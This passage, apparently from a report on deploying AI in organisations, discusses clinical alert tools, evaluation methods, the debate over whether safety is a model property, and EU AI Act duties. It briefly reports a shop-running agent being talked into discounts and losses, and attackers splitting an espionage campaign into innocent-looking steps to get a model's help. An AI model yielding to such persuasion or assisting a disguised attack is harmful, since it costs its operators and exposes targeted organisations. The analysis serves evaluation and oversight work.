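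Nurses and doctors also viewed the system differently. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the doctors were less sure. One doctor said that a call came an hour after every order for blood cultures, a test for infection. If so, the model was partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion, much like the imaginary risk score that depended on how many blood tests doctors had ordered. Another doctor described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow". One nurse said that some doctors had at first worried about being sued if they chose not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

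The nurses had trained in person, while the doctors had heard about the system in meetings and by email, much like the staff of the west ward. This difference in training could explain the difference in trust. But the nurses also ran the system, while the doctors had to put up with its interruptions, so the interviews can't separate the effect of training from that of the interruptions. Four of the 15 people interviewed had also helped develop the program.

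The model was fairly portable. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later test in which it remained accurate on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. But the software doesn't include the nurses' habit of reading the record before phoning, so another hospital would have to teach that habit or rediscover it.

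Interviews can't show whether patients did better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports what happened after two emergency departments adopted a different model. Staff completed the recommended treatment 5 percentage points more often, and deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where nurses reported telling the doctor or other clinician in charge about the model's warning. This suggests that it helps when a nurse passes on the warning, although nurses may have been more likely to do so for patients who were obviously ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

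Other hospitals have automated the job of passing on alerts. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports on 11 hospitals in the RWJBarnabas Health system that sent a commercial deterioration score straight to the phones of rapid response teams, instead of leaving it on a screen that busy staff might miss. In a study of 23,132 patients, risk-adjusted deaths in hospital fell by 18%. That figure is for the score and the notifications together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the notifications.

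### Eye photographs in bright rooms

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Google developed a model that detects the damage in photographs about as well as specialists do. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used the model. The nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting weeks for an answer, and the model could give one within minutes.

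The photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide, but only two of the clinics had a room that nurses could darken. The model's designers had made it refuse unclear photographs to avoid mistakes, and in the first six months it refused 21% of 1,838 images. Clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist, even when the nurse thought the eye was healthy, and the visit could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part. Slow internet also held up the queue, since each image could take more than a minute to upload.

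Rejecting bad photographs is sensible if the aim is to grade the rest accurately. But the rejections burdened patients, and a test of accuracy on clear images doesn't measure that burden, so this is a good example of the framing trap. Curtains would have helped, and so would having a specialist look at the rejected photographs before anybody travelled. An engineer could also have helped by making the model better at reading dim images, which might be more practical in a clinic that can't spare a room.

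The trouble here started with conditions in the room where nurses took the photographs, not with distrust or misunderstanding of the model. A nurse who understood why the model had rejected a photograph would still have had to retake it in the same room.

### When the software disagrees with the radiologist

Radiologists at a large American hospital had difficulty knowing what to make of AI tools' answers. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments that used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's ages from images of their bones. In all three, the tools' answers often conflicted with the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

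Only the lung radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. When the software disagreed with them, they went back to the scan and tried to work out what the AI might have responded to. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI. The radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the tools had little influence on their judgements.

Since all three departments were in one hospital and none of the tools provided explanations for their output, the study supports the claim that working practices affect how people use a model. But the tools also produced different kinds of output. Software that marks a spot on a lung scan shows a radiologist where to look, whereas a bone age is a single number. Part of the difference in how departments used the tools may therefore come from the form of the output, which engineers control. Radiologists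 also need time to look at a scan again, which not every department has.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let medical practitioners understand how a model reaches its recommendations, so that they can think critically about whether to change their own judgement. The Duke team did nearly the opposite. The lung radiologists' experience suggests a middle position, because they could engage critically with software that gave no reasons by reading the scans themselves.

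Another response is to stop having people and software judge the same image together. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar propose giving radiologists and AI clearly separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Rajpurkar describes the present arrangement as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles would spare radiologists many unexplained disagreements with the software, but somebody would still have to decide which cases the software handles alone and notice when that stops being safe.

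### Danger now and risk later

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to send an investigator. The score is calculated from county records and is meant to predict long-term outcomes, such as whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Reinmund and colleagues cite research showing that workers may care more about immediate danger. The score might be low for a child with a fresh injury whose family has never had contact with the county, and high for a child in no present danger whose family has a long record.

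Workers also hear the caller's account, which isn't available to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had produced wrong scores for some children, and that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have recommended. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9 percentage points with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 points with the tool's recommendations alone.

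Hidden predictors, which Reinmund and colleagues list as a challenge that reduces reliance, were useful here because relying less on a wrong score is an improvement. A manager who counted every disagreement with the software as a failure of adoption would discourage the judgements that protected children from its errors. When Kawakami and colleagues studied the same workers in 2022, some of them felt pressure not to override the tool too often. They also knew little about how it worked and tried to guess from the scores they saw.

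Both comparisons show that the workers changed the outcome, so we can't determine the tool's effect from its scores alone. Neither shows that the workers' decisions were better for the children, since a smaller gap between groups can result from good or bad judgements.

### Tools that write, talk and act

All four deployments involved software that makes a particular kind of prediction. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, in *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, consider only such tools and leave open how well their work applies to generative AI. They expect some challenges, such as extra work, to arise with any kind of model.

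Some recent deployments of language models fit the framework well. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on a model that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and raises a red flag if it finds a serious problem. Across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. At first, the tool made little difference to how often visits ended with a red flag unresolved. That rate fell after Penda coached clinicians, asked respected colleagues to promote the tool and tracked how people used it. The pattern resembles that of Sepsis Watch, although Penda may also have improved the software in the meantime.

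AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are meant to reduce doctors' work. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, one scribe reduced the time doctors spent on notes by roughly a tenth, while another made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. The drafts sometimes contained mistakes, so checking them replaced some of the work of writing.

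Other challenges take a different form with language models. A predictive tool has a fixed target, such as re-referral within two years, and staff can discover that it is the wrong one. A language model has no single target, because users set it a new task with each request. Two nurses on the same ward may use it for quite different purposes, which neither the manager nor the developer may know about.

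The English fall-prevention staff looked for causes in a list of features and found nothing they could act on. Language models create almost the opposite problem, because they readily suggest causes and recommend services whether or not there are good grounds for them. They also make limited understanding harder to notice. Radiologists facing an unexplained mark know that they don't understand it, but the people in Palod and colleagues' experiment felt that they understood an AI after reading an argument that another model had written.

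The eleven challenges fit agents least well, because they assume that a tool produces an output and a person interprets it and acts. An agent that reads a customer's complaint and issues a refund does all of this itself. No employee makes the decision, so no employee can miss the output when making it. The difficult choices are about what the agent may do without asking and who checks afterwards.

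People can also persuade an agent to make bad decisions. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes, it sold some goods for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Persuasion can't change a sepsis score, and none of the eleven challenges describes this problem. In a later trial, the shop did better with newer models and procedures that made the agent check costs before quoting a price. Because Anthropic changed the model and the rules together, the improvement is only weak evidence for the practical claim. The customers were also colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent, so the results might be different in a real shop.

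Finally, Reinmund and colleagues assume that an organisation has chosen and introduced the tool, but staff can now start using a chatbot without telling anyone. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% of employees who used AI at work admitted to hiding it and presenting the results as their own. A manager who doesn't know a tool is in use can't train anyone to use it, and colleagues can't warn each other about its mistakes.

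### A workshop with eleven cards

If an organisation knows about its tools, staff can try to anticipate the mismatches. Reinmund and colleagues turned their list of challenges into a workshop. Each challenge has a printed card, with a definition on the front and an example and questions on the back. Participants pass the cards around, discuss whether each problem could affect their project, and place it on a chart by likelihood and severity.

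They then plan what to do about the most serious ones. In the current version, people sketch eight ideas in eight minutes, then turn the worksheet over to read a list of ready-made countermeasures. The full collection has 50, covering topics such as training, interface design and who is accountable for what.

Reinmund and colleagues tried an earlier version with 26 practitioners at two English organisations that were introducing machine learning tools. Ten worked for a council's adult social services department and 16 for a network of primary care practices. The council group discussed all eleven challenges in 105 minutes. The primary care group was short of time, discussed three in 47 minutes and did not reach the planning stage. The researchers interviewed nine people from the council and two from the primary care network.

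Participants liked having physical cards, which they could hand to a colleague or move around the chart while they argued. Ten of the 11 people interviewed had used the examples, and several valued those from outside their own field. A data analyst said the workshop had shown that machine learning is "not just the tech". The council's director realised how much data sharing a wider launch would require. In the primary care group, a specialist responsible for introducing the tool heard for the first time how little confidence some clinicians had in it. Two council employees later said they had discussed the countermeasures in other meetings.

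In the version participants tried, they only chose countermeasures from a spreadsheet, and the director said that this "stifled any kind of wider creative thinking". Reinmund and colleagues added the eight-minute exercise in response, but have not yet run a workshop with it. Participants disagreed about what "severe" meant, since some thought of the project's success and others of the organisation's reputation. Non-technical staff found the language abstract. One of the primary care interviewees thought that discussing problems without planning solutions had just "got everyone riled up".

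The card on mismatched objectives is meant to prompt people to ask whether a tool predicts what frontline staff need to know, but it doesn't ensure that a group will answer that question. At the council, people instead discussed how ten workers might have ten different ideas, and how the tool could make their decisions more consistent. Consistency may well be valuable, but in Allegheny County the workers' disagreements with the tool were worth keeping.

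The trial can't show that the workshop prevents any problems. Reinmund and colleagues had no control group and didn't follow the projects over time, and they say they were studying how much people valued the method. Any two-hour meeting between a director, data analysts and frontline managers might have produced some of the same discoveries. Reinmund already knew both organisations well and helped to run the sessions, and seven of the primary care participants had taken part in the pilot, which may have led to kinder comments. None of the frontline health staff gave an interview. The participants were all practitioners and nobody attended as a patient or care recipient, so the groups had to imagine what the tool's decision subjects would consider severe.

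The participants also could not carry out some countermeasures on their own. A council can train its own staff, but it may need a software company to change an interface or a regional health body to share data. One manager asked how to deal with another organisation that has a lot of influence over a problem but would gain nothing from solving it.

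## How can a system be evaluated together with its users and setting?

A workshop can help staff imagine what might go wrong with a new tool, but someone still has to check whether those problems occur. Engineers usually test an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. Benchmarks are cheap, and buyers can compare systems directly because every system is tested on the same questions.

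Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients a week, of whom 50 need urgent treatment. Triage nurses decide who can wait, and on their own they identify 40 of the 50 urgent patients, or 80%. When engineers test a new triage tool on the same patients' records, it identifies 45, or 90%.

The hospital lets the nurses make the final decision when they use the tool. When it flags someone they would have sent to the waiting room, they assume it is a false alarm, so they act on only 36 of its 45 correct flags. The tool also misses five urgent patients. The nurses used to catch four of those, but now they relax when the tool rates a patient as safe to wait, and they catch only one. The department identifies 37 urgent patients a week, three fewer than before it had the tool.

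The benchmark score could not have predicted this, because the result depends on what nurses do with the tool's answers. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call a system's immediate outputs first-order effects and the longer-term consequences of its use second-order effects. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, and not always well. A model may have seen the test questions in training, and developers may tune it to the test in ways that make it worse in ordinary use. Benchmarks also rarely define what score would be good enough for a particular purpose.

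### Three ways to test an explanation

Interpretability is harder to score than accuracy because there is no list of right answers. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that researchers relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of testing.

| Level | Who takes part | Example | Cost | What a good result shows |
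|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on a real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation | High | The explanation helps with that task |
| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task | Volunteers use the explanation to predict the model's output | Moderate | People can understand that kind of explanation |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the rules in the model | Low | Very little, unless earlier tests with people support the measure |

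At the human-grounded level, researchers can also ask volunteers which of two explanations is better, or what change to the input would produce a different output. A refused loan applicant needs to answer the second question, so a test based on it would be more relevant to applicants than one based on preferences.

For tests on real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanation with one written by a person. This is a demanding comparison, because a list of vital signs may help a nurse more than no explanation but still be much less useful than one sentence from an experienced colleague.

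A functionally grounded test is appropriate once tests with people have validated its measure. But a measure that works for one purpose can fail for another. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a short formula helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at correcting its biggest mistake. In 2020, Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and others found that results on simplified tasks did not predict how well explanations helped people make real decisions.

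Researchers still have a strong reason to prefer the simplified tasks, which take less time. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey on language software, reported that application-grounded tests were rare because they take so long. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to find out which features of a task matter, such as time pressure or the user's expertise, so that results could carry over from one task to another. They imagined a table of explanation methods and real tasks, but filling it would take 400 studies with 20 of each.

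Faithfulness is an exception, because engineers can test it properly without any volunteers.

### From one answer to a whole society

Safety tests have a similar gap between the model and its use. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, start from a lesson of safety engineering, that checking each component separately is not enough when people and software interact in many different ways. The team, from Google DeepMind, proposes evaluating AI at three layers, which it illustrates with misinformation:

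- **Capability:** how often does the system produce false statements?
- **Human interaction:** do people believe them? This depends on who is reading and on whether the application labels AI-generated content clearly.
- **Systemic impact:** does widespread use damage public knowledge or trust in the media? This depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

A system that gets one answer in a hundred wrong may mislead more people than one that gets one in ten wrong, if only the second system's users check its answers. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They propose three layers of evaluation, covering capability, human interaction and systemic impact, which researchers can work on at the same time.

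The team also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of by October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, few covered human interaction or systemic impact, and about three-quarters tested only text. That count is now out of date, and researchers have since run many experiments on how people rely on language models.

Systemic impact is the hardest layer to evaluate. An effect can be too small to detect in any one user and still matter across millions of people. If trust in the news falls after a company launches a chatbot, an election or a scandal could be the cause instead. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and evidence from comparable technologies before release. A company could also release a product in some regions first, which would give researchers a temporary comparison group.

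### Putting people into the test

Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators and stakeholders to first agree on which problem to examine and what improvement to aim for. Evaluators would then combine red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system, with field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use it normally. Field tests would run over days or weeks because people change how they use a tool as they get to know it. Evaluators would also randomly assign participants to conditions and record what participants do after reading an answer.

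Schwartz and colleagues propose shared testing hubs to run this work, with experts from universities, industry and civil society. They acknowledge that such work is slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal a system's effects on democracy or the economy.

Schwartz had earlier helped plan a programme of this kind at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan trips. These tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. Spoilers, for example, represented confidential information.

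The pilot had three levels of testing: a fixed set of prompts, red teaming and field testing. Trained annotators judged 508 of the resulting conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. The NIST (2025) report gives example scores for three applications, with 10 as the highest risk. Readers can compare the scores along each row but not between applications.

| | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
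|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The trip planner and television guide scored as safer on the fixed prompts than in field testing, while the meal planner scored as riskier. The meal planner may have differed because its prompts were unusually awkward, including a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". The fixed-prompt scores come only from annotators, while the other scores also include testers' opinions, but the pattern is the same when only the annotators' judgements are counted.

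Field testers reported no spoilers from the television guide but gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness, which a test that only counted spoilers would have missed. The trip planner's testers saw less risk in it than the annotators did (1.67 against 3.06), perhaps because someone planning a trip doesn't check every fact. In 111 of 964 assessments, the annotators themselves could not determine whether the application had broken its rules.

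NIST defines field testing as testing what happens when people use an application "in realistic settings", but a tester planning an imaginary trip faces no real consequences if the application is wrong. The testers also had no manager, colleagues or workplace rules, so the pilot covered interaction between people and AI much better than it covered organisations.

Mark Przybocki of NIST says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance. According to the article, ARIA is not a certification programme. NIST has since tried to help organisations design tests for their own settings. It published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in August and a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September.

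### What a trust score measures

ARIA's questionnaire asked field testers whether they trusted the application and could rely on it, but neither answer counts towards the example scores. Answers to such questions show what people are willing to say about their attitude at one moment. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) give several reasons why the results are hard to compare. Researchers define trust in different ways, and one popular questionnaire was designed for automation in general rather than AI. In many studies, people answer questions in a single session about a simplified task in which they risk nothing.

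Trust scores are also hard to interpret. It is unclear what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, or whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Benk and colleagues ask how one could compare the same score for a self-driving car when a failure would cause a delay and when it would kill a passenger.

They argue that this undermines even experiments that only compare two designs. That seems too strong. If researchers assign nurses at random to one of two screens and ask them all the same questions, a clear difference in the averages shows that the screen affected their answers. But it doesn't show which screen is better, because nurses may trust a screen more when it hides mistakes.

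Benk and colleagues suggest two approaches. One is to measure trust in every relationship around a system over time and combine the results in a weighted average. The relationships might include a doctor's trust in fracture-detection software and a patient's trust in the doctor who uses it. But nobody has established what the weights should be, and the average could hide important differences between relationships. With equal weights, for example, scores of 7 for the doctor and 1 for the patient give the same average as two scores of 4.

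The other approach is to measure whether people can work well with the system, instead of measuring trust. For instance, a patient with no pain or swelling might question a diagnosis of a broken wrist, and the doctor might then show them the marks on the X-ray and images of similar fractures. Researchers could record how long the two took to agree and how the patient's confidence in the doctor and the software changed. Quick agreement might only mean that the patient gave in, so researchers would also have to check whether the wrist was broken.

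Behaviour is a better measure of appropriate reliance than reported trust, because what people say about their trust often doesn't match what they do. But counting how often people agree with a system is not enough. If a nurse agrees with a tool in 90 cases out of 100 and would have made the same decision in 85 of them anyway, the tool may have changed only five decisions. Researchers can identify the changed decisions by recording the nurse's decision before and after the tool gives its answer, then check which was right.

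Behaviour is a poor measure of trust when a manager orders staff to follow the tool. The same is true for patients, who usually make no decision about the tool. Questionnaires and interviews are more useful in these cases, and they can also help explain why nurses ignore a tool that works.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Developers often test a model's safety before anyone knows where people will use it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without a context. Their essay is mainly about misuse, such as phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. The text of a phishing email may contain only a deadline and a request to click on a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes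 the email. To refuse every request for a phishing email, the model would have to refuse requests for ordinary emails too.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They think any model can be misused, so red teaming should give early warning of new kinds of attack, so that others can prepare, rather than test whether misuse is possible. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds the most powerful attack it can may have to admit that it is releasing a dangerous product.

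They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting. This claim is about where to act, so it doesn't contradict the view that safety can't be defined without a context. For example, it makes sense to fit seat belts at the factory even though a car's safety also depends on the driver and the road.

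A more direct reply is that engineers can test for some dangerous capabilities in a laboratory. Whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, for example, depends on the model and its tools. Weidinger and colleagues include hazardous capabilities in their first layer for this reason. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it has to run these tests before release, because nobody can recall the weights or monitor every copy afterwards. Such tests already affect releases. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

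Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept these tests as a form of early warning. The remaining disagreement is about what can be concluded from a good result. A model that fails to break into any network during testing is unlikely to break into one for a criminal, at least until someone gives it better tools. But a model may refuse every openly criminal request and still help a criminal who hides the purpose.

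A case that Anthropic reported in November 2025 supports both sides. Attackers that Anthropic believed were backed by the Chinese state used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking steps and pretended to be testing security. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the model lacked the context to recognise the attack. Anthropic discovered it by monitoring how customers used their accounts. But the campaign also depended on skills that earlier models lacked, and tests before release could measure those skills.

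The argument from missing context is weaker for an AI agent that writes the email, builds the website and collects the passwords, because it has information about every step of the crime. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several agents.

### The tool and everything around it

A hospital that is about to buy a tool knows the context, so it can test more than the model. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, propose evaluating an "intervention ensemble", meaning the model together with the knowledge and practices that people need to benefit from it. They compare it to a drug, which may cure at one dose, do nothing at a lower one and kill at a higher one. A drug trial therefore tests the drug together with instructions for its use. An ensemble has six elements:

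1. The use case, which sets out how the tool should benefit patients or the health system.
2. The task, including how staff will use the output in their decisions.
3. Thresholds for success, compared with the alternatives.
4. Performance across different groups of patients.
5. The conditions in which the tool works, and those in which it probably won't.
6. A plan for monitoring it.

One example is IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs taken at ordinary clinics. In its trial at ten clinics, staff without specialist training used a standard camera after four hours of instruction. The researchers decided beforehand that the software had to detect more than 75% of patients with the disease and clear more than 77.5% of those without it. It detected 87% and cleared 90%. In earlier studies, eye specialists had detected between 33% and 73% of cases under similar conditions.

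The trial did well on most of the six elements, but it did not show whether patients reached a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight. McCradden and colleagues also found no published plan for monitoring the software. These gaps matter because accurate tools often fail to improve care. In a review they cite, two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials were no better than standard care.

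Alex John London, who helped write the framework, has compared opaque AI to drugs that nobody fully understands. He and his coauthors consider interpretability desirable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for using a tool. Clinicians do need to know when the tool works, when it fails and how it compares with the alternatives.

One disadvantage of testing the whole ensemble is that if patients do better, nobody knows whether the model, the training or the extra attention helped them. The ensemble is also harder to describe than a drug's dose, because it includes things like the tact with which Duke's nurses phoned doctors about sepsis. A hospital with fewer nurses would have a different ensemble, so it could not simply rely on another hospital's results. A company could also blame any failure on the hospital for not following the instructions. Trials at several hospitals with different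 staffing would help, much as early drug trials test a range of doses.

When a hospital is deciding whether to use a tool, it still seems right to evaluate the model together with its users and setting, since patients never encounter the model alone. Testing the model by itself is still the cheapest way to find its faults. McCradden and colleagues have not yet tested whether using their framework improves care.

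### A plan for the triage tool

The emergency department could combine both kinds of test in five steps. The limits in this table are illustrative, and a real hospital would agree on limits with clinicians and patients before seeing any results.

| Step | Measure | Comparison group | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past records | Share of urgent patients flagged, overall and by age, sex and first language; false alarms | Nurses' decisions on the same patients | The tool catches fewer urgent patients than the nurses, or its figure for any group is over 5 points below its overall figure |
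| 2. Simulation | Nurses' decisions on written cases against the clock, counted separately for the tool's right and wrong answers | Similar nurses without the tool | Nurses with the tool miss more urgent cases |
| 3. Silent running for three months | Share of urgent patients flagged from live data, and when the answer arrives | The result from past records, and nurses' decisions on the same patients | The share is over 5 points lower than on past records or below the nurses' figure, or one answer in ten arrives after the nurse has decided |
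| 4. Live trial for a year | Share of urgent patients whom nurses pick out; time to treatment; harm to patients while they wait | Randomly chosen weeks without the tool | Nurses pick out fewer urgent patients, harm increases, or there is no benefit by the end of the year |
| 5. Monitored use | The same measures every three months | The trial's results, and one random week a month without the tool | Nurses do no better with the tool than without it, or the maker changes the software and nobody has retested it |

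The hospital first has to define "urgent". It could count patients who need intensive care, emergency surgery or another life-saving treatment within six hours. Patients who are treated promptly may never become that ill, so a panel of clinicians should also review a random sample of the other patients without seeing the tool's answers. Evaluators should also watch the nurses at work before the first step. If the tool needs a blood pressure reading and nurses take one only after triage, the past records will include a reading that isn't available when the triage decision is made.

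The simulation should reveal the problem in the opening example, where nurses dismissed the tool's correct flags and relaxed when it missed someone. The hospital can also use it to test explanations. One group of nurses could see the tool's reasons, another a short note from an experienced colleague, and a third only the answer. If the reasons don't help nurses recognise the tool's mistakes, the hospital can leave them out.

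During silent running, the tool receives live data but staff don't see its answers. This protects patients from its mistakes while engineers look for missing readings and slow connections.

The live trial would cover about 1,300 urgent patients in the 26 weeks with the tool and 1,300 in the 26 weeks without it. If nurses picked out 74% of them with the tool and 80% without it, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. In a single week, the same difference would be three patients and could easily be due to chance. Deaths are too rare to be the main measure. If one urgent patient in 200 died after waiting too long, each half of the trial would have six or seven such deaths, and even if there were twice as many with the tool, the difference could be due to chance. An independent board should therefore investigate every death as it happens and have the power to stop the trial.

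The tool may also affect patients who are not urgent. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, it will produce 95 false alarms a week alongside 45 correct flags. When nurses act on many of the false alarms, other patients wait longer, so the hospital should count how many people leave before seeing a doctor. Evaluators could also give nurses and patients a questionnaire about trust. A low score wouldn't stop the trial, but it would be a reason to interview people.

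Nurses may carry habits from weeks with the tool into weeks without it, which would make its effect look smaller. Randomly assigning whole hospitals to use the tool or not would avoid this but would require many hospitals. In monitored use, the weeks without the tool also show whether nurses are losing the ability to manage on their own. But if the tool raises the share of urgent patients whom nurses identify from 80% to 88%, they will miss about four more urgent patients in each week without it. The hospital might therefore reduce these weeks to a few a year once the results have been stable for some time.

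## How have laws, standards and governments used the idea?

A hospital can choose to test a triage tool together with the nurses who use it. Laws and official standards can require such work. They also specify who must do it, which may be the company that builds a system, the organisation that uses it, or both.

### Guidelines without penalties

The European Commission's expert group adopted the sociotechnical view in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and they apply this standard to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. On this view, two hospital wards could run the same software and only one would have trustworthy AI. The guidelines also call for explanations suited to their audience, such as laypeople, regulators or researchers.

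Under the guidelines, which are voluntary, developers should build the seven requirements into their systems, deployers should make sure the systems they use meet them, and everyone else should be able to ask that the requirements be met.

NIST took a similar approach in January 2023 with its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is also voluntary. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. The framework treats AI systems as socio-technical by nature. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists its qualities of trustworthy AI, which include safety, security, accountability, privacy and fairness. The framework also distinguishes explainability from interpretability, terms that many writers use interchangeably. Explainability concerns the mechanism that produces an output, while interpretability concerns what the output means, given the system's purpose. This definition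 of interpretability includes a purpose but not a particular person, so it covers about half of the definitional claim.

The framework groups the work into four functions, of which only "measure" is mainly about the model. A bank with a credit model would "govern" by deciding who can switch the model off, "map" by working out whom it affects, "measure" by testing its errors, and "manage" by choosing which problems to fix first.

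NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, reported in March that version 1.1 had not been released and that the four functions would stay. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, so there was no version 1.1 to cite.

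Some standards apply to the organisation rather than its software. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and an outside body can certify that the organisation complies. A bank could hold this certificate and still have a poor credit model, as long as it had procedures for finding and handling the model's faults. A buyer therefore can't judge whether a model is trustworthy from the certificate alone, though engineers may also be wrong to look only at the model.

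### One loan application under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is binding. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. In the earlier example, a woman scored 550 points when the bank required 600. If a software company built the model and the bank uses it, four articles of the Act matter to her.

| Article | Who owes a duty to whom | In the loan case | Applies from |
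|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The maker to the deployer | The company tells the bank what the model is for, how accurate it is and how to read a score | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The maker, through its design | The loan officer can understand the score's limits and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer to regulators, staff and the people affected | The bank trains the officer, monitors the model, keeps logs and tells the applicant that it uses AI | 2 December 2027 |
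| 86 | The deployer to the person affected | The bank explains the score's role and the main elements of its decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This comes close to the definitional claim because it defines transparency by what a particular party can do with the output. But the maker has to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a model that explains nothing could comply. The maker also has to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". When a bank uses a system to assess loans, the bank is the deployer, so the instructions could reach its compliance department but not the loan officer.

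Article 14 requires that the system enable the people who oversee it, such as the loan officer, to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough. They argue that the duty falls mainly on the maker, whereas over-reliance also comes from the design of the task and the setting in which people do it. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, making people think before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, which supports this argument. A bank could have the loan officer form a view before the score appears, but Article 14 does not require that.

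Article 26 of the Act covers the bank's duties as a deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. Of these, staff on the west ward lacked authority. But the bank can still organise the work as it likes, and an officer who has to defend every override to an auditor has less authority than the job description suggests. The sellers who avoided the pricing tool Kuro were in that position.

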